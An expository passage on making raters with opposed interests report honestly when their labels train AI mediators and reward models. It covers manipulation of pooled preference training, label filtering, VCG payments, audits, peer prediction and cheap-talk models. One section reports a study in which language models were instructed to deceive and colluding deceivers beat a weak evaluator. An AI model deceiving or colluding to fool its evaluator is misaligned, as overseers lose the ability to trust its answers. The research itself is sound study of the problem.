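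The 2025 paper finds that existing methods are open to manipulation, while Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled training becomes strategyproof when labels contain no noise. These findings are compatible because noisy labels let raters exaggerate their preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who slightly prefers an answer picks it only slightly more than half the time. A score gap of 1/4 gives 56%, and a gap of 3/4 gives 68%. The share of labels therefore reflects how strongly a rater prefers an answer, and a rater can fake a stronger preference by picking the favourite every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in this setting, multiplying one's true weights by any number above 1 always helps, and a larger number always helps more. Without noise, an honest rater already picks the favourite every time, so they cannot exaggerate further.

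Raters with opposing stakes have little room to exaggerate on questions about money, because they already choose the option that favors them almost every time. In a logistic choice model, a buyer whose preference gap between two refunds is 5 picks the larger one 99.3% of the time when answering honestly, so exaggerating could add less than one percentage point. He has more room to exaggerate on questions he cares little about, including those where he can pretend to dislike whatever helps the seller. A developer can remove that room by keeping only which option each rater prefers, not how strongly, before counting votes.

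### One model in place of a lottery

If each answer's probability equals its share of the votes, the result is a random dictatorship on every question. A direct implementation would train a separate model for each rater and pick one at random to answer each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can give every rater the same expected payoff as this random draw, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

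Suppose the mediator decides equally often whether to refund $100 or nothing and whether to refund $50 or nothing. Buyers have three-quarters of the votes. The lottery pays the refund 75% of the time on both questions, for an average refund of $56.25. A model whose only feature is the size of the refund can't match that 75% on both, because any weight that favors refunds makes it pay the $100 more often than the $50. But with a weight of 1.35 per $100, it pays the $100 about 79.4% of the time and the $50 about 66.2% of the time, so the average refund is also $56.25.

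The model's impact, the vector that determines everyone's payoff, changes one-for-one with the weights, at least for features that the questions vary. The developer can therefore average the raters' ideal impacts and solve for the weights that produce that average. Pooled training on noiseless labels produces the same model without this calculation, provided that each rater supplies the same share of labels on every question.

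The guarantee holds only if the developer fixes each rater's chance of being drawn before seeing any reports. Raters don't need to know those chances, because honest reporting is their best strategy whatever the chances are. If the developer instead gave more weight to raters who seemed to care more, raters could again gain by exaggerating.

### What the votes leave out

Like pooled training, the lottery ignores how strongly raters feel, so it can lose an arbitrarily large share of the achievable welfare. The proof by Wojtowicz and colleagues uses raters who strongly disagree about one thing and weakly agree about another, as many buyers and sellers do.

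Suppose both parties would gain $1 from settling quickly, and the mediator's questions come in two kinds, equally common:

- $60 paid quickly or $40 paid slowly
- $60 paid slowly or $40 paid quickly

The buyer always votes for $60 and the seller for $40, so each votes for the quick option half the time. A mediator that follows the vote of a randomly chosen party therefore settles quickly in half of all disputes, as often as one that picks a proposal at random. A mediator that always chose the quick option would pay the same average refund and make both parties better off, but the developer can't learn this from the votes. The developer could discover the shared interest by also asking the parties to compare two proposals with the same refund and different speeds.

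Drawing a rater at random and using their favourite answer does better by the measure used for the 1/k result. If no answer gives anyone a negative payoff, each of k raters gets their favourite answer at least one time in k, so the expected total payoff is at least 1/k of the highest possible total. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the gain over a coin toss, so a method can score zero or below.

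The losses on the four sets of real choices were smaller but still considerable. The table compares a random dictatorship, in which everyone is equally likely to be chosen, with the model that maximises total welfare. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people favouring the more and the less popular answer.

| Choices | Majority margin | Share of the achievable gain lost |
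|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The lottery lost more when people agreed less. Even on the trolley problems, people split roughly 70–30 on average (a margin of 0.41). A buyer and a seller who disagree on every question have a margin of 0, well outside the range of these data. Most of the participants also had nothing at stake in the cases they judged. The food-donation data come closest to a dispute because the 19 participants had different roles in a food rescue program, but they were choosing who should receive donations, not dividing money among themselves.

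One result favours the random dictatorship lottery. When people's choices were highly consistent, welfare varied less from person to person under the lottery than under pooled training or the model with the highest total welfare.

### When the model picks the best of several answers

When a policy picks the highest-scoring of more than two answers, even noiseless labels may not reflect what raters prefer. An and Du credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with helping to discover that preference training ranks answers by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues also pointed out that this gives raters an incentive to misreport, because they can help their favourite answer by ranking its strongest rival last.

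Suppose three buyers rank a refund first, a replacement second, and a repair third, while two sellers rank a replacement first, a repair second, and a refund third. All five raters label each of the three pairs of options. The reward model then ranks the options by how many comparisons they win, as Bradley–Terry scores do when every pair gets the same number of labels.

| Labels | Refund | Replacement | Repair |
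|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Buyers rank replacement last | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Sellers also rank repair first | 6 | 2 | 7 |

With honest labels, the mediator orders a replacement. The buyers can get a refund by falsely labelling repair as better than replacement. If the sellers expect this, they can put repair first to prevent the refund. Repair then wins, and all five raters have labelled it better than replacement, although they all believe replacement is better.

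In the scheme that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, the buyers' lie would hurt them, because the model would sometimes have to choose between repair and replacement, and their labels would make it choose repair more often. A policy that always outputs the top-scoring option never faces that choice, so the false label hurts the buyers only if repair wins outright. This case is more realistic because developers usually train policies toward the highest score.

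### Why filtering out bad labels doesn't help

Another group of methods treats false labels as contamination to find and remove. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a correction to the Bradley–Terry formula for each label:

P(the chosen output is preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected + δ)))

Here δ is the correction, and most labels should have a δ of zero. Training fits the scores and the corrections together, with a penalty proportional to the size of each correction. If a label strongly contradicts the scores learned from the others, correcting it increases the loss less than changing the scores to fit it, which limits how much any one label can affect the scores.

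Bukharin and colleagues' training method allows for deliberate false labels as well as careless ones. On simulated robot tasks, it did better than standard training under three kinds of mistaken label, including labels that were wrong on the clearest comparisons. It also improved a language model's dialogue and summaries, as judged by another model. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, 2025) describes a related method that detects mislabelled comparisons. It found substantial noise in a public set of labels released by Anthropic, and removing the suspect labels improved training.

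These methods assume that one true set of scores exists and that most labels reflect it. Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error in the scores that includes a term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels out of n. The term vanishes only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than n. When buyers and sellers all label to their own advantage, s/n stays the same however many disputes they rate, and there is no honest majority to compare the false labels with.

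When one side supplies more labels than the other, the correction can make the bias worse. In the earlier lending example, lenders supplied three labels favouring 12% interest for every borrower label favouring 9%, and pooled training gave 12% a lead of ln 3, or 1.10. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 per unit of correction. The borrowers' labels contradict the majority, so the method discounts them, and the lead grows to ln 5, or 1.61. A model that samples answers from the learned probabilities would now choose 12% in 83% of cases instead of 75%. Deleting the borrowers' labels would increase the lead further.

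A developer who knows which side each rater is on can use these methods more safely by applying them to each side separately. Among buyers' labels, one that favours the smaller of two refunds stands out and may well be a mistake. But it could also come from a buyer who was honest about the damage, and a filter that deleted it would then remove one of the few labels that carried information about the facts.

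## Paying raters to be honest

A developer who cannot identify the false labels can try to make lying unprofitable. Once the marketplace pays rewards or collects fines, the no-information result no longer applies. A payment can depend on how much a party's report harms the other side, on facts that come to light later, or on what other raters report.

### Charging each party for its influence

Suppose the mediator must choose between a $40 refund and a repair. The repair would cost the seller $15, so she prefers it to the refund by $25. The buyer would have to wait for the repair, which makes it worth only $30 to him, so he prefers the refund by $10. Overall, the repair is better by $15. But if the marketplace followed whichever party claimed the stronger preference, the buyer could get the refund by claiming to prefer it by more than $25.

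The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each party for the harm that its report does to the other. Without the seller's report, the marketplace would follow the buyer's report and order the refund. Her report changes the outcome to a repair, which makes the buyer $10 worse off, so she pays $10. The buyer pays nothing because his report doesn't change the outcome.

Neither party can now gain by lying. To get the refund, the buyer would have to claim a preference above $25, and he would then pay $25 for something worth $10 to him. The seller could avoid her charge by claiming a preference below $10, but she would lose a repair worth $25 to her. Exaggerating would not help her either, because her charge depends on the buyer's figure, not her own.

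The same reasoning covers any number of options. Let V_B(x) and V_S(x) be what option x is worth to the buyer and the seller. If the marketplace chooses x, the buyer's payoff after the charge is

V_B(x) − [max V_S − V_S(x)] = [V_B(x) + V_S(x)] − max V_S

where max V_S is the value of the seller's favourite option. The buyer cannot affect that last term. What remains is the total, and the marketplace maximises the total as long as he tells it the truth.

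The seller's $10 has to go to the marketplace. If it went to the buyer, he could claim a preference of $24 and collect $24. Because the payment goes to the marketplace, only the marketplace gains from a pure refund dispute. If the only options are refunds of $0 and $100, each party values winning at $100, and the winner pays the marketplace $100 for the harm to the loser.

Groups can also cheat the mechanism. Suppose the marketplace is choosing a general policy, and two merchants each prefer repairs by $25 while a buyer prefers refunds by $60. If all three report honestly, refunds win. If the merchants each claim $100, repairs win and neither merchant pays, because the other's $100 alone would have outweighed the buyer's $60.

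### From reward models to pairwise choices

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies these payments to the training of language models. In its setting, several groups, such as the departments of a company, share one fine-tuned model. Each group submits a reward model and its number of members. The provider then maximises the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving the model away from its starting point.

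Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by misreporting, for example by understating how much it likes its least favourite answers. Charging each group the amount by which its report lowers the objective for everyone else makes honesty its best strategy. For common training penalties, Sun and colleagues prove that any other payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy differs from theirs only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report.

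They tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, with one group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted humorous ones. Without payments, a group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or by subtracting part of the other group's reward model from its own, like the buyer in the earlier example who pretended to dislike whatever helped the seller. With payments, either lie raised the group's charges by more than the group gained.

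The calculation takes a lot of computation, because the provider needs one extra training run per group to find out what model it would have trained without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping those runs early, which keeps honesty optimal but may mean the provider has to pay a group. The provider can instead reuse versions saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but gives a weaker guarantee. Their groups also share core values and differ only in emphasis, so they are much less opposed than a buyer and a seller.

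A buyer can seldom say what every possible settlement is worth to him. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate such values from pairwise choices. In their example, a grid operator needs households to shift their heating and cooling, and each household knows how uncomfortable that would be but could hardly put a price on it. The method has four steps:

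1. The operator picks K pairs of possible schedules that together reveal as much as possible about a household's costs.
2. The household says which schedule in each pair it prefers.
3. The operator fits the household's costs to its own answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. The operator chooses the plan with the lowest total estimated cost and sets VCG payments from the other households' estimated costs.

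With probability at least 1 − δ, no pattern of false answers can earn a household more than a term of order

d · √(log(1/δ) / K)

where d is the number of features in the cost model and the expression leaves out smaller logarithmic factors. The possible gain therefore falls as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The same term limits how much an honest household can lose by taking part. If the operator keeps alternating between asking questions and running the market, the total gain from lying over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average gain per round shrinks toward zero.

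Landolt and colleagues simulated households whose true cost parameters lay between 0.1 and 0.5 and asked each household 1,000 questions. When the operator paid households their estimated costs, a household that overstated its parameters by 0.2 gained up to $0.22, compared with at most $0.01 under VCG payments. A buyer with one $100 complaint would not answer 1,000 questions, though a merchant might.

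### What honesty costs when both sides can walk away

Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that VCG payments need not balance and can lose the planner money. To see how large the loss can be, suppose the seller owes the buyer nothing but could still repair the item for a fee. The repair is worth v to the buyer and costs the seller c. Each party knows only its own number, which is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. If the repair went ahead whenever v exceeded c, the average gain per dispute would be $16.67.

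Under VCG, the buyer pays c, the cost his request imposes on the seller, and the seller receives v, the benefit she brings to the buyer. Both are honest, and every worthwhile repair takes place. But the marketplace has to add v − c for each repair, which averages $16.67 per dispute and equals the repairs' entire net value.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no scheme escapes this problem. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) restates their theorem: if both parties to a trade take part voluntarily and without subsidy, no mechanism is always efficient when each has private information and nobody knows beforehand whether the trade is worthwhile.

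In the repair example, a buyer with a higher v must expect a larger profit, or he would claim a lower v to get a better price. To keep him honest, his expected profit has to rise with v at a rate equal to his chance of getting the repair, which is 60% when v is $60. Starting from zero, his expected profit reaches v²/200, which is $18 when v is $60 and averages $16.67 across all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must also keep $16.67 on average. Together they must keep an average of $33.33, but the repairs create only half that much value.

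Without a subsidy, the best the marketplace can do is order a repair only when v exceeds c by at least $25. The average gain is then $14.06 instead of $16.67 (9/64 instead of 1/6 on a scale from 0 to 1), or about 84% of what is possible. Repairs take place in 28% of disputes instead of 50%, but most of the lost repairs would have produced little gain.

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a simple bargaining game reaches this maximum. Each party names a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the buyer offers $8.33 plus two-thirds of v, and the seller asks for $25 plus two-thirds of c. If v is $60 and c is $40, he offers $48.33 and she asks for $51.67, so they don't trade, even though the repair would have gained them $20 between them. The marketplace could instead ask both parties for their true figures and apply these formulas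 itself. Both would then report honestly, but the same repairs would be lost.

Researchers later found some ways around the theorem. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* recounts that trade comes close to full efficiency when there are many buyers and sellers. Two parties can also sometimes trade efficiently if they expect large gains and an uninformed third party can cover the shortfall. A marketplace can be that third party if users agree to its terms before any dispute. It could charge each party $8.33 per dispute in advance, which would cover the average subsidy and leave each with an expected gain of $8.33. A buyer who later found the repair was worth less than about $41 to him would regret signing up, so the terms would have to bind him.

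### Audits and fines

VCG payments reveal what the outcomes are worth to the parties. To find out what happened to the item, the marketplace has to check some of the claims. Suppose a buyer gains G from a false claim, the marketplace inspects a share q of returned items, and it fines him F if an inspection exposes the lie. Lying costs him qF on average, so honesty pays if

q · F > G

If the lie is worth $50 and the marketplace inspects 5% of items, the fine must be more than $1,000. If it also takes back the $50 from anyone it catches, a fine just above $950 is enough.

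Few buyers would risk a $1,000 fine over a $100 purchase, and some could not pay it. If the marketplace caps the fine at $100, it has to inspect the item in more than half of disputes. At $20 per inspection, that raises the average cost per dispute from $1 to more than $10. The marketplace can threaten a merchant with more, because she can lose her account, but she may also gain more from a lie. If each dollar she takes off a report saves her $2 in later disputes, understating it by $40 gains her $80. At the original inspection rate of 5%, the fine must then exceed $1,600.

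Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose they catch 80% of false claims and wrongly reject 2% of honest ones. Lying then raises the chance of failing an inspection by only 78 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed $50 / (0.05 × 0.78), or about $1,282. An honest buyer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying that fine, which costs him $1.28 on average and may put him off making a small complaint.

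A flat fine is also harsh on a buyer who sincerely values $40 of damage at $50. The marketplace can instead make the fine grow with the square of the error, which raises b in the shading formula. If it inspects 5% of items and charges a fine of $1 times the squared error in dollars, the buyer who shaded his report by $25 would shade it by only about $4. A $10 mistake would cost a buyer $100 if the marketplace inspected the item.

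Checks work only if the parties cannot predict them. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations, such as hospitals, that pool their data to train a model. Each earns more if its data makes the model assign a higher probability to a hidden test set. An organisation that knew the test set could discard any data that did not fit it, so Sim and colleagues conclude that the value of the data must depend on something the organisations do not know. They also warn that an organisation may add noise to its data to stop others from benefiting. Under their payment scheme, an organisation that does this earns less, but the proof assumes that each organisation wants the highest payment, so a rival with enough to gain from a bad model could still spoil its data.

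### Paying in influence instead of money

Paying every user for every answer can be impractical, so Hao and Duan reward accurate workers with more weight in later rounds. Their platform asks workers for probabilities, such as the chance that a road is congested, and learns the truth after a delay from sensors in the road. It then updates each worker's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α · average squared error)

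α is a small number that sets how quickly a bad record counts against a worker. Every weight falls over time, but an accurate worker's falls more slowly, so that worker's share of the total weight grows.

The squared error matters because an honest report minimizes its expected value. Suppose a worker believes that the chance of congestion is 60%. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected squared error of 0.24, while reporting 1 gives 0.4. A cruder rule might give a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The same worker would then expect a weight of 0.3 for honestly reporting 0.6, but 0.6 for reporting 0.8.

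Hao and Duan prove that several standard weighting methods also reward lying. Expectation-maximisation estimates the truth from the reports themselves, so a worker can look reliable by siding with the majority. Hedge shrinks a worker's weight exponentially with their error, and workers with strong beliefs can gain by exaggerating them. The median gives workers no reason to lie, but it keeps giving poor workers the same weight as good ones.

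Under Hao and Duan's rule, workers are honest, and over T rounds with N workers the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T ln N / 2), so the excess per round shrinks toward zero. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one held over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. When the platform could ask only one worker per round, it took 2,500 rounds to give that worker nearly 80%. Even if the recorded truth used to check reports is wrong up to 5% of the time, a worker's best report is within 0.05 of what the worker believes. When GPT-2 was trained to detect whether radio channels were busy, labels combined in this way gave better results than labels from the rival methods.

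These workers want weight for its own sake and do not care whether the road is congested, but a merchant wants weight because she can use it to lower refunds. She could report accurately on small disputes and lie in a large one. With five workers and 500 rounds, the formula for α gives about 0.05, so even a completely false report would reduce her weight by only about 5%. A one-time buyer has no later rounds, so he loses nothing by lying. The marketplace would also have to learn the truth about every dispute it uses to update the weights, which is much harder than reading a traffic sensor.

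### Paying for agreement with other raters

A marketplace that never learns the truth can still compare raters' reports with one another. A rater's own impression is evidence of what other raters probably saw, so the marketplace can pay each rater according to how well their report predicts someone else's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed this method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) and called it *peer prediction*.

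Suppose two neutral reviewers study the same file. Half of all items arrive damaged, and each reviewer independently gets the right impression 80% of the time. A reviewer who sees damage should put the probability that the other sees it too at 68%, and one who sees none should put it at 32%. The marketplace treats a report of "damaged" as a 68% forecast that the other reviewer will say "damaged", and a report of "undamaged" as a 32% forecast. It pays each reviewer $10 minus $10 times the squared error of the forecast, which is $8.98 if the two reports agree and $5.38 if they differ.

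If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer who saw damage can expect to earn $7.82 by reporting it and $6.53 by denying it, a difference of about $1.30 in favor of honesty.

Those payments are enough for a rater who doesn't care about the verdict, but a buyer who gains $30 from a report of "damaged" would need payments about 23 times as large, up to $208 per report on a $100 sale. The marketplace could subtract a fixed sum to bring the average payment down to zero, but an honest buyer would still be $83 worse off when the other report disagreed with his than when it agreed.

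The buyer also needs an honest peer, and the only other person who saw the item is the seller. If the seller always says "undamaged", the payments reward the buyer for saying "undamaged" too, whatever he saw. Comparing his report with those of other buyers of the same product does not help, because they all gain from reporting damage. They will agree without conspiring, and each will collect $8.98. Even neutral reviewers could earn more by always saying "damaged" than by being honest.

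Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) instead compares how common an answer is with how common people predicted it would be. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer, and the scheme rewards answers that are more common than predicted. If 60% say "damaged" and the average prediction was 45%, that answer earns ln(0.60/0.45), or about 0.29, while "undamaged" loses about 0.32. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so they should expect their honest answer to be more common than predicted. But if half the raters are buyers who always say "damaged" and half are sellers who never do, everyone can predict a 50–50 split. Both answers then earn zero, so the scheme gives neither group a reason to change its answers.

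Later designs fixed some of the early weaknesses. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes one scheme that pays raters at least as much for shared honesty as for any other stable pattern of reports. But most schemes require advance knowledge of how raters' impressions relate to one another, such as the 68% in the example. Schemes that don't require this knowledge cannot rule out a coordinated swap, in which everyone reports undamaged items as damaged and damaged items as undamaged. Han and colleagues have the marketplace learn these relationships over many rounds and lower its payments as it becomes more certain. They assume that raters care only about their own payment in the current round, and so have no stake in the decision.

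### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models on questions that no trusted judge can answer. Several participant models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without and then with another participant's answer to read. The second participant's score is the improvement:

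log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

An empty answer does not improve the prediction, so it scores zero. Participants who always give the same answer also score zero, because the expert can already predict it. If all the models have the same prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score. When their beliefs differ, honesty is still close to optimal if the pool is large and everyone in it comes from the same population, but a buyer and a seller are only two participants and come from different populations.

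For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields and hid the correct answers from the method. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was a far smaller model, with 135 million parameters. The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs that each contrasted a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, which restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

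Peer prediction often worked best when the expert was much weaker than the participants. It still detected deception when the participant was more than 100 times as large as the expert, while judges that rated answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

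The scores are less reliable outside those conditions. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, their correlation with correctness was −0.16, compared with 0.24 for a direct judge of the same size. Average scores closely followed accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) but not in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge they tended to be higher where accuracy was lower (−0.56). A refund dispute depends on particular facts and a judgment of value, so it has little in common with the subjects where the method did best.

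Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, not participants who collude. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored below the honest models, but when two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when half the participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. One liar is already half the participants in a dispute between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent.

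The deceptive models also had nothing to gain from deceiving anyone. A seller's agent that denied damage in every dispute would score zero and earn no reward for honesty, because its answers would carry no information. But if that reward was worth $5 and each successful denial saved the seller $40, she would still tell the agent to deny everything.

### Where payment is not allowed

Courts generally forbid paying a witness for the content of their testimony, since the payment would give the witness a stake. A party may usually cover a witness's expenses and pay an expert's fee. But the experiment with forensic experts suggests that when one side pays the fee, it can bias a score even if it doesn't depend on the result. To pay witnesses only for accurate testimony, the court would have to know what happened, which is usually what it needs the testimony to establish. If the court treated the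 verdict as the truth, it would reward witnesses for whatever persuaded the jury.

VCG payments would be worse still for a tool that recommends whether to jail a defendant until trial. The mechanism measures how much each side wants an outcome by how much it would pay for it. A rich defendant could outbid the prosecutor, while a poor one who valued her freedom just as much could not. The prosecutor would also be bidding with public money.

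Fines fail for a different reason. A $1,000 fine for a false denial would do little to deter a defendant who faces ten years in prison. A longer sentence would deter more, but an innocent defendant whom the court disbelieved would serve the extra years too.

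## What can be learned when two informed parties contradict each other

A court that cannot pay the two sides for accuracy can still listen to both and decide what to believe. Suppose the buyer and seller know the loss, the judge does not, and neither side can prove anything. If their interests are exactly opposed, the no-information result applies and the judge learns nothing. If their interests are slightly less opposed, they can reveal a lot, depending on who speaks, in what order and about what.

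### One biased adviser

Suppose first that the judge hears only the buyer. The loss is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, and the buyer's ideal refund exceeds it by a fixed amount, his bias. His dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the refund and that ideal. The judge then awards a refund equal to the best estimate of the loss. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that in games like this the buyer can reveal only which of several ranges contains the loss.

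The judge could not rely on an exact figure. If the judge believed it, a buyer with a loss of $40 and a bias of $2.50 would say $42.50. A judge who expected this would subtract $2.50, so the buyer would say $45, and so on. Ranges are more credible because exaggerating means moving up a whole range, which may give the buyer more than he wants. With a bias of $2.50, the most he can reveal is this:

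| Loss | Refund |
|---|---|
| $0 to $10 | $5 |
| $10 to $30 | $20 |
| $30 to $60 | $45 |
| $60 to $100 | $80 |

At a loss of $30, his ideal refund is $32.50, and refunds of $20 and $45 are both $12.50 away from it. If the loss is slightly smaller, he prefers $20, and if it is slightly larger, he prefers $45, so he names the right range in both cases. Each range is wider than the one below it by four times his $2.50 bias.

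With a bias of $11.11, the buyer reveals only whether the loss is above or below $27.78. With a bias of $25 or more, he reveals nothing, and the judge always pays $50. The judge's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is $9.13 when the bias is $2.50, $18.22 when it is $11.11, and $28.87 when the buyer reveals nothing. These are best cases, because a judge who expects empty talk will ignore the buyer, who then has no reason to say anything meaningful. The prediction that a biased adviser will be vague also comes from this model, but the language models in *Truthful AI Advisors* did not behave that way.

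A developer who trains on the buyer's statement should therefore record a range. With a range of $30 to $60, a proposal of $45 ranks above one of $70, but proposals of $40 and $50 rank equally.

### A second adviser who hears the first

Krishna and Morgan add a second adviser, who also knows the loss and hears the first one's advice before speaking. Suppose the buyer has a bias of $2.50, and a friend who watched him open the parcel has a bias of $11.11 in the same direction. If neither knew about the other, the judge could combine their ranges and reduce the typical error slightly, from $9.13 to $9.02. But if each knows about the other, the best outcome in which both influence the refund has boundaries at $1.39, $12.78 and $34.17, and the typical error rises to $15.72. The friend's bias forces the top boundary down, so the judge can no longer tell a $40 loss from a $90 one. The judge does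 better by ignoring the friend. Krishna and Morgan prove that a more biased adviser on the same side never helps, as long as a larger loss never leads to a smaller refund.

An adviser with the opposite bias does help. Let the seller speak first, and let the buyer, whose bias is now $20, answer her. The judge pays the seller's figure unless the buyer names one at least $40 higher (twice his bias), in which case the judge pays his. Suppose the loss is $40, so the buyer's ideal refund is $60:

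- If the seller says $40, the buyer can accept that or demand $80 or more. Both $40 and $80 are $20 from his ideal, so he gains nothing by objecting.
- If she says $30, he can get $70, which is much closer to his ideal, and he objects.
- If she says $15, he can object and get exactly $60.

Understating the loss makes the seller pay more than $40, so she tells the truth.

This stops working for losses above $60. If the seller named a figure that high, the buyer would have to answer with more than $100, the top of the scale, and no judge would believe that. The judge therefore learns only that the loss is above $60, and pays $80. Across all losses, the typical error is still only $7.30. With only the buyer's report, the judge would learn just whether the loss was above or below $10, and the typical error would be $24.66.

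The seller's bias can be any size, but the order of speaking matters. If the seller wants a figure $50 below the loss and the buyer wants one $33 above it, the judge can learn every loss up to about $33 when the buyer speaks last, but nothing when the seller speaks last. The judge also needs to know the buyer's bias. If the judge assumes it is $20 and it is actually $15, the seller can understate the loss by $5 without giving the buyer a reason to object. If it is actually $25, the buyer will object even when the seller is honest.

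Krishna and Morgan call a party with a bias of $50 or more on this scale an extremist. Whatever the loss, an extremist buyer likes a $100 refund at least as much as the correct one. Two extremists on opposite sides reveal nothing, which Krishna and Morgan call the Crossfire Effect. Unlike the no-information result, which covers any procedure but requires exactly opposed interests, the Crossfire Effect also applies to parties who agree about some things. However, it assumes that each adviser speaks only once and that larger losses never lead to smaller refunds.

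In the 2001 version of their paper, Krishna and Morgan add a chance for rebuttal and find that advisers with opposite biases can then reveal the full truth. Reversing the order in the example suggests why. If the buyer spoke first and a seller with a bias of $20 answered, the judge could learn every loss above $40. Each order reveals the losses that the other misses, so a longer exchange could cover the whole scale.

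A developer could use the seller's figure as the training target whenever it is below $60 and the buyer does not dispute it. A higher figure would show only that the loss was above $60.

### Two reports that clash

Developers more often collect the two ratings separately, so neither party can respond to the other. If the buyer reports $60 and the seller $40, at least one report is false, but the judge cannot tell which.

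The judge can still look for a refund that would not reward either party for lying. Suppose that, on a scale of $0 to $100, the buyer reports a loss of $60 and the seller reports $40. The buyer's ideal refund is $30 above the true loss, and the seller's is $20 below it. If the loss was $40, the buyer lied, and he would prefer any refund between $40 and $100 to one of $40. If the loss was $60, the seller lied, and she would prefer any refund between $20 and $60 to one of $60. To deter both, the judge must set the refund at either $100 or no more than $20. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) proved that such a refund exists for every pair of conflicting reports if the two biases add up to no more than half the scale. Here they add up to exactly half. Both parties can then be expected to tell the truth, so their reports would not conflict.

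Battaglini finds it implausible that a judge who hears $60 and $40 would pay $20, because the judge would have to believe that the loss was $20 although neither party reported that. If each party has even a tiny chance of misjudging the loss, a clash most likely means that one of them made an honest mistake. A sensible judge would then pay something between the two reports, and at least one party could again gain by shading its report. A developer who trains only on matching reports, hoping that fear of a clash kept the parties honest, is relying on a threat that no sensible judge would carry out.

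### Asking each party a different question

The parties cannot contradict each other if the judge asks them about different things. Suppose a settlement sets a refund and a deadline for paying it, and the right settlement is $40 within 30 days. The buyer wants $20 more but has no bias about the deadline. The seller wants to pay $20 less and take 20 days longer, and she cares as much about a day as about a dollar.

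The judge asks the seller for the right refund. The judge also asks the buyer how much smaller the right number of days is than the right number of dollars, and subtracts his answer from her figure to get the deadline. If he honestly answers 10, the seller can lower the refund only by shortening her own deadline:

| Seller reports | Settlement | Distance from her ideal of $20 within 50 days | Sum of squares |
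|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 within 40 days | $30 and 10 days | 1,000 |
| $40 | $40 within 30 days | $20 and 20 days | 800 |
| $30 | $30 within 20 days | $10 and 30 days | 1,000 |
| $20 | $20 within 10 days | $0 and 40 days | 1,600 |

The honest answer, $40, brings her closest to her ideal, so she gives it. The buyer's answer can change only the deadline, and he and the judge agree on that, so he is honest too.

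Battaglini (2002) concludes that two or more advisers can almost always reveal everything about several issues, however large the conflict of interest. The main exception is a pair whose biases lie along the same line, such as a buyer and a seller who disagree only about the refund.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, point out that real decisions have limits, which can make contradictory reports possible again. In their example, two experts advise on a fixed budget, and their answers can add up to more than the whole budget. In the refund case, if the seller reports $10 and the buyer answers 30, the implied deadline is minus 20 days. The judge again needs a response that punishes both possible liars, which may not exist if the biases are large. If each issue has a fixed range and the parties pull in opposite directions on one of them,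 full honesty is impossible once either party's bias exceeds half the range on both issues.

Answers about one issue can also reveal something about another. *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) shows that this limits how much a biased adviser will reveal. For instance, if badly damaged items usually deserve faster payment, a buyer with no bias about the deadline may still exaggerate the urgency to suggest a larger loss.

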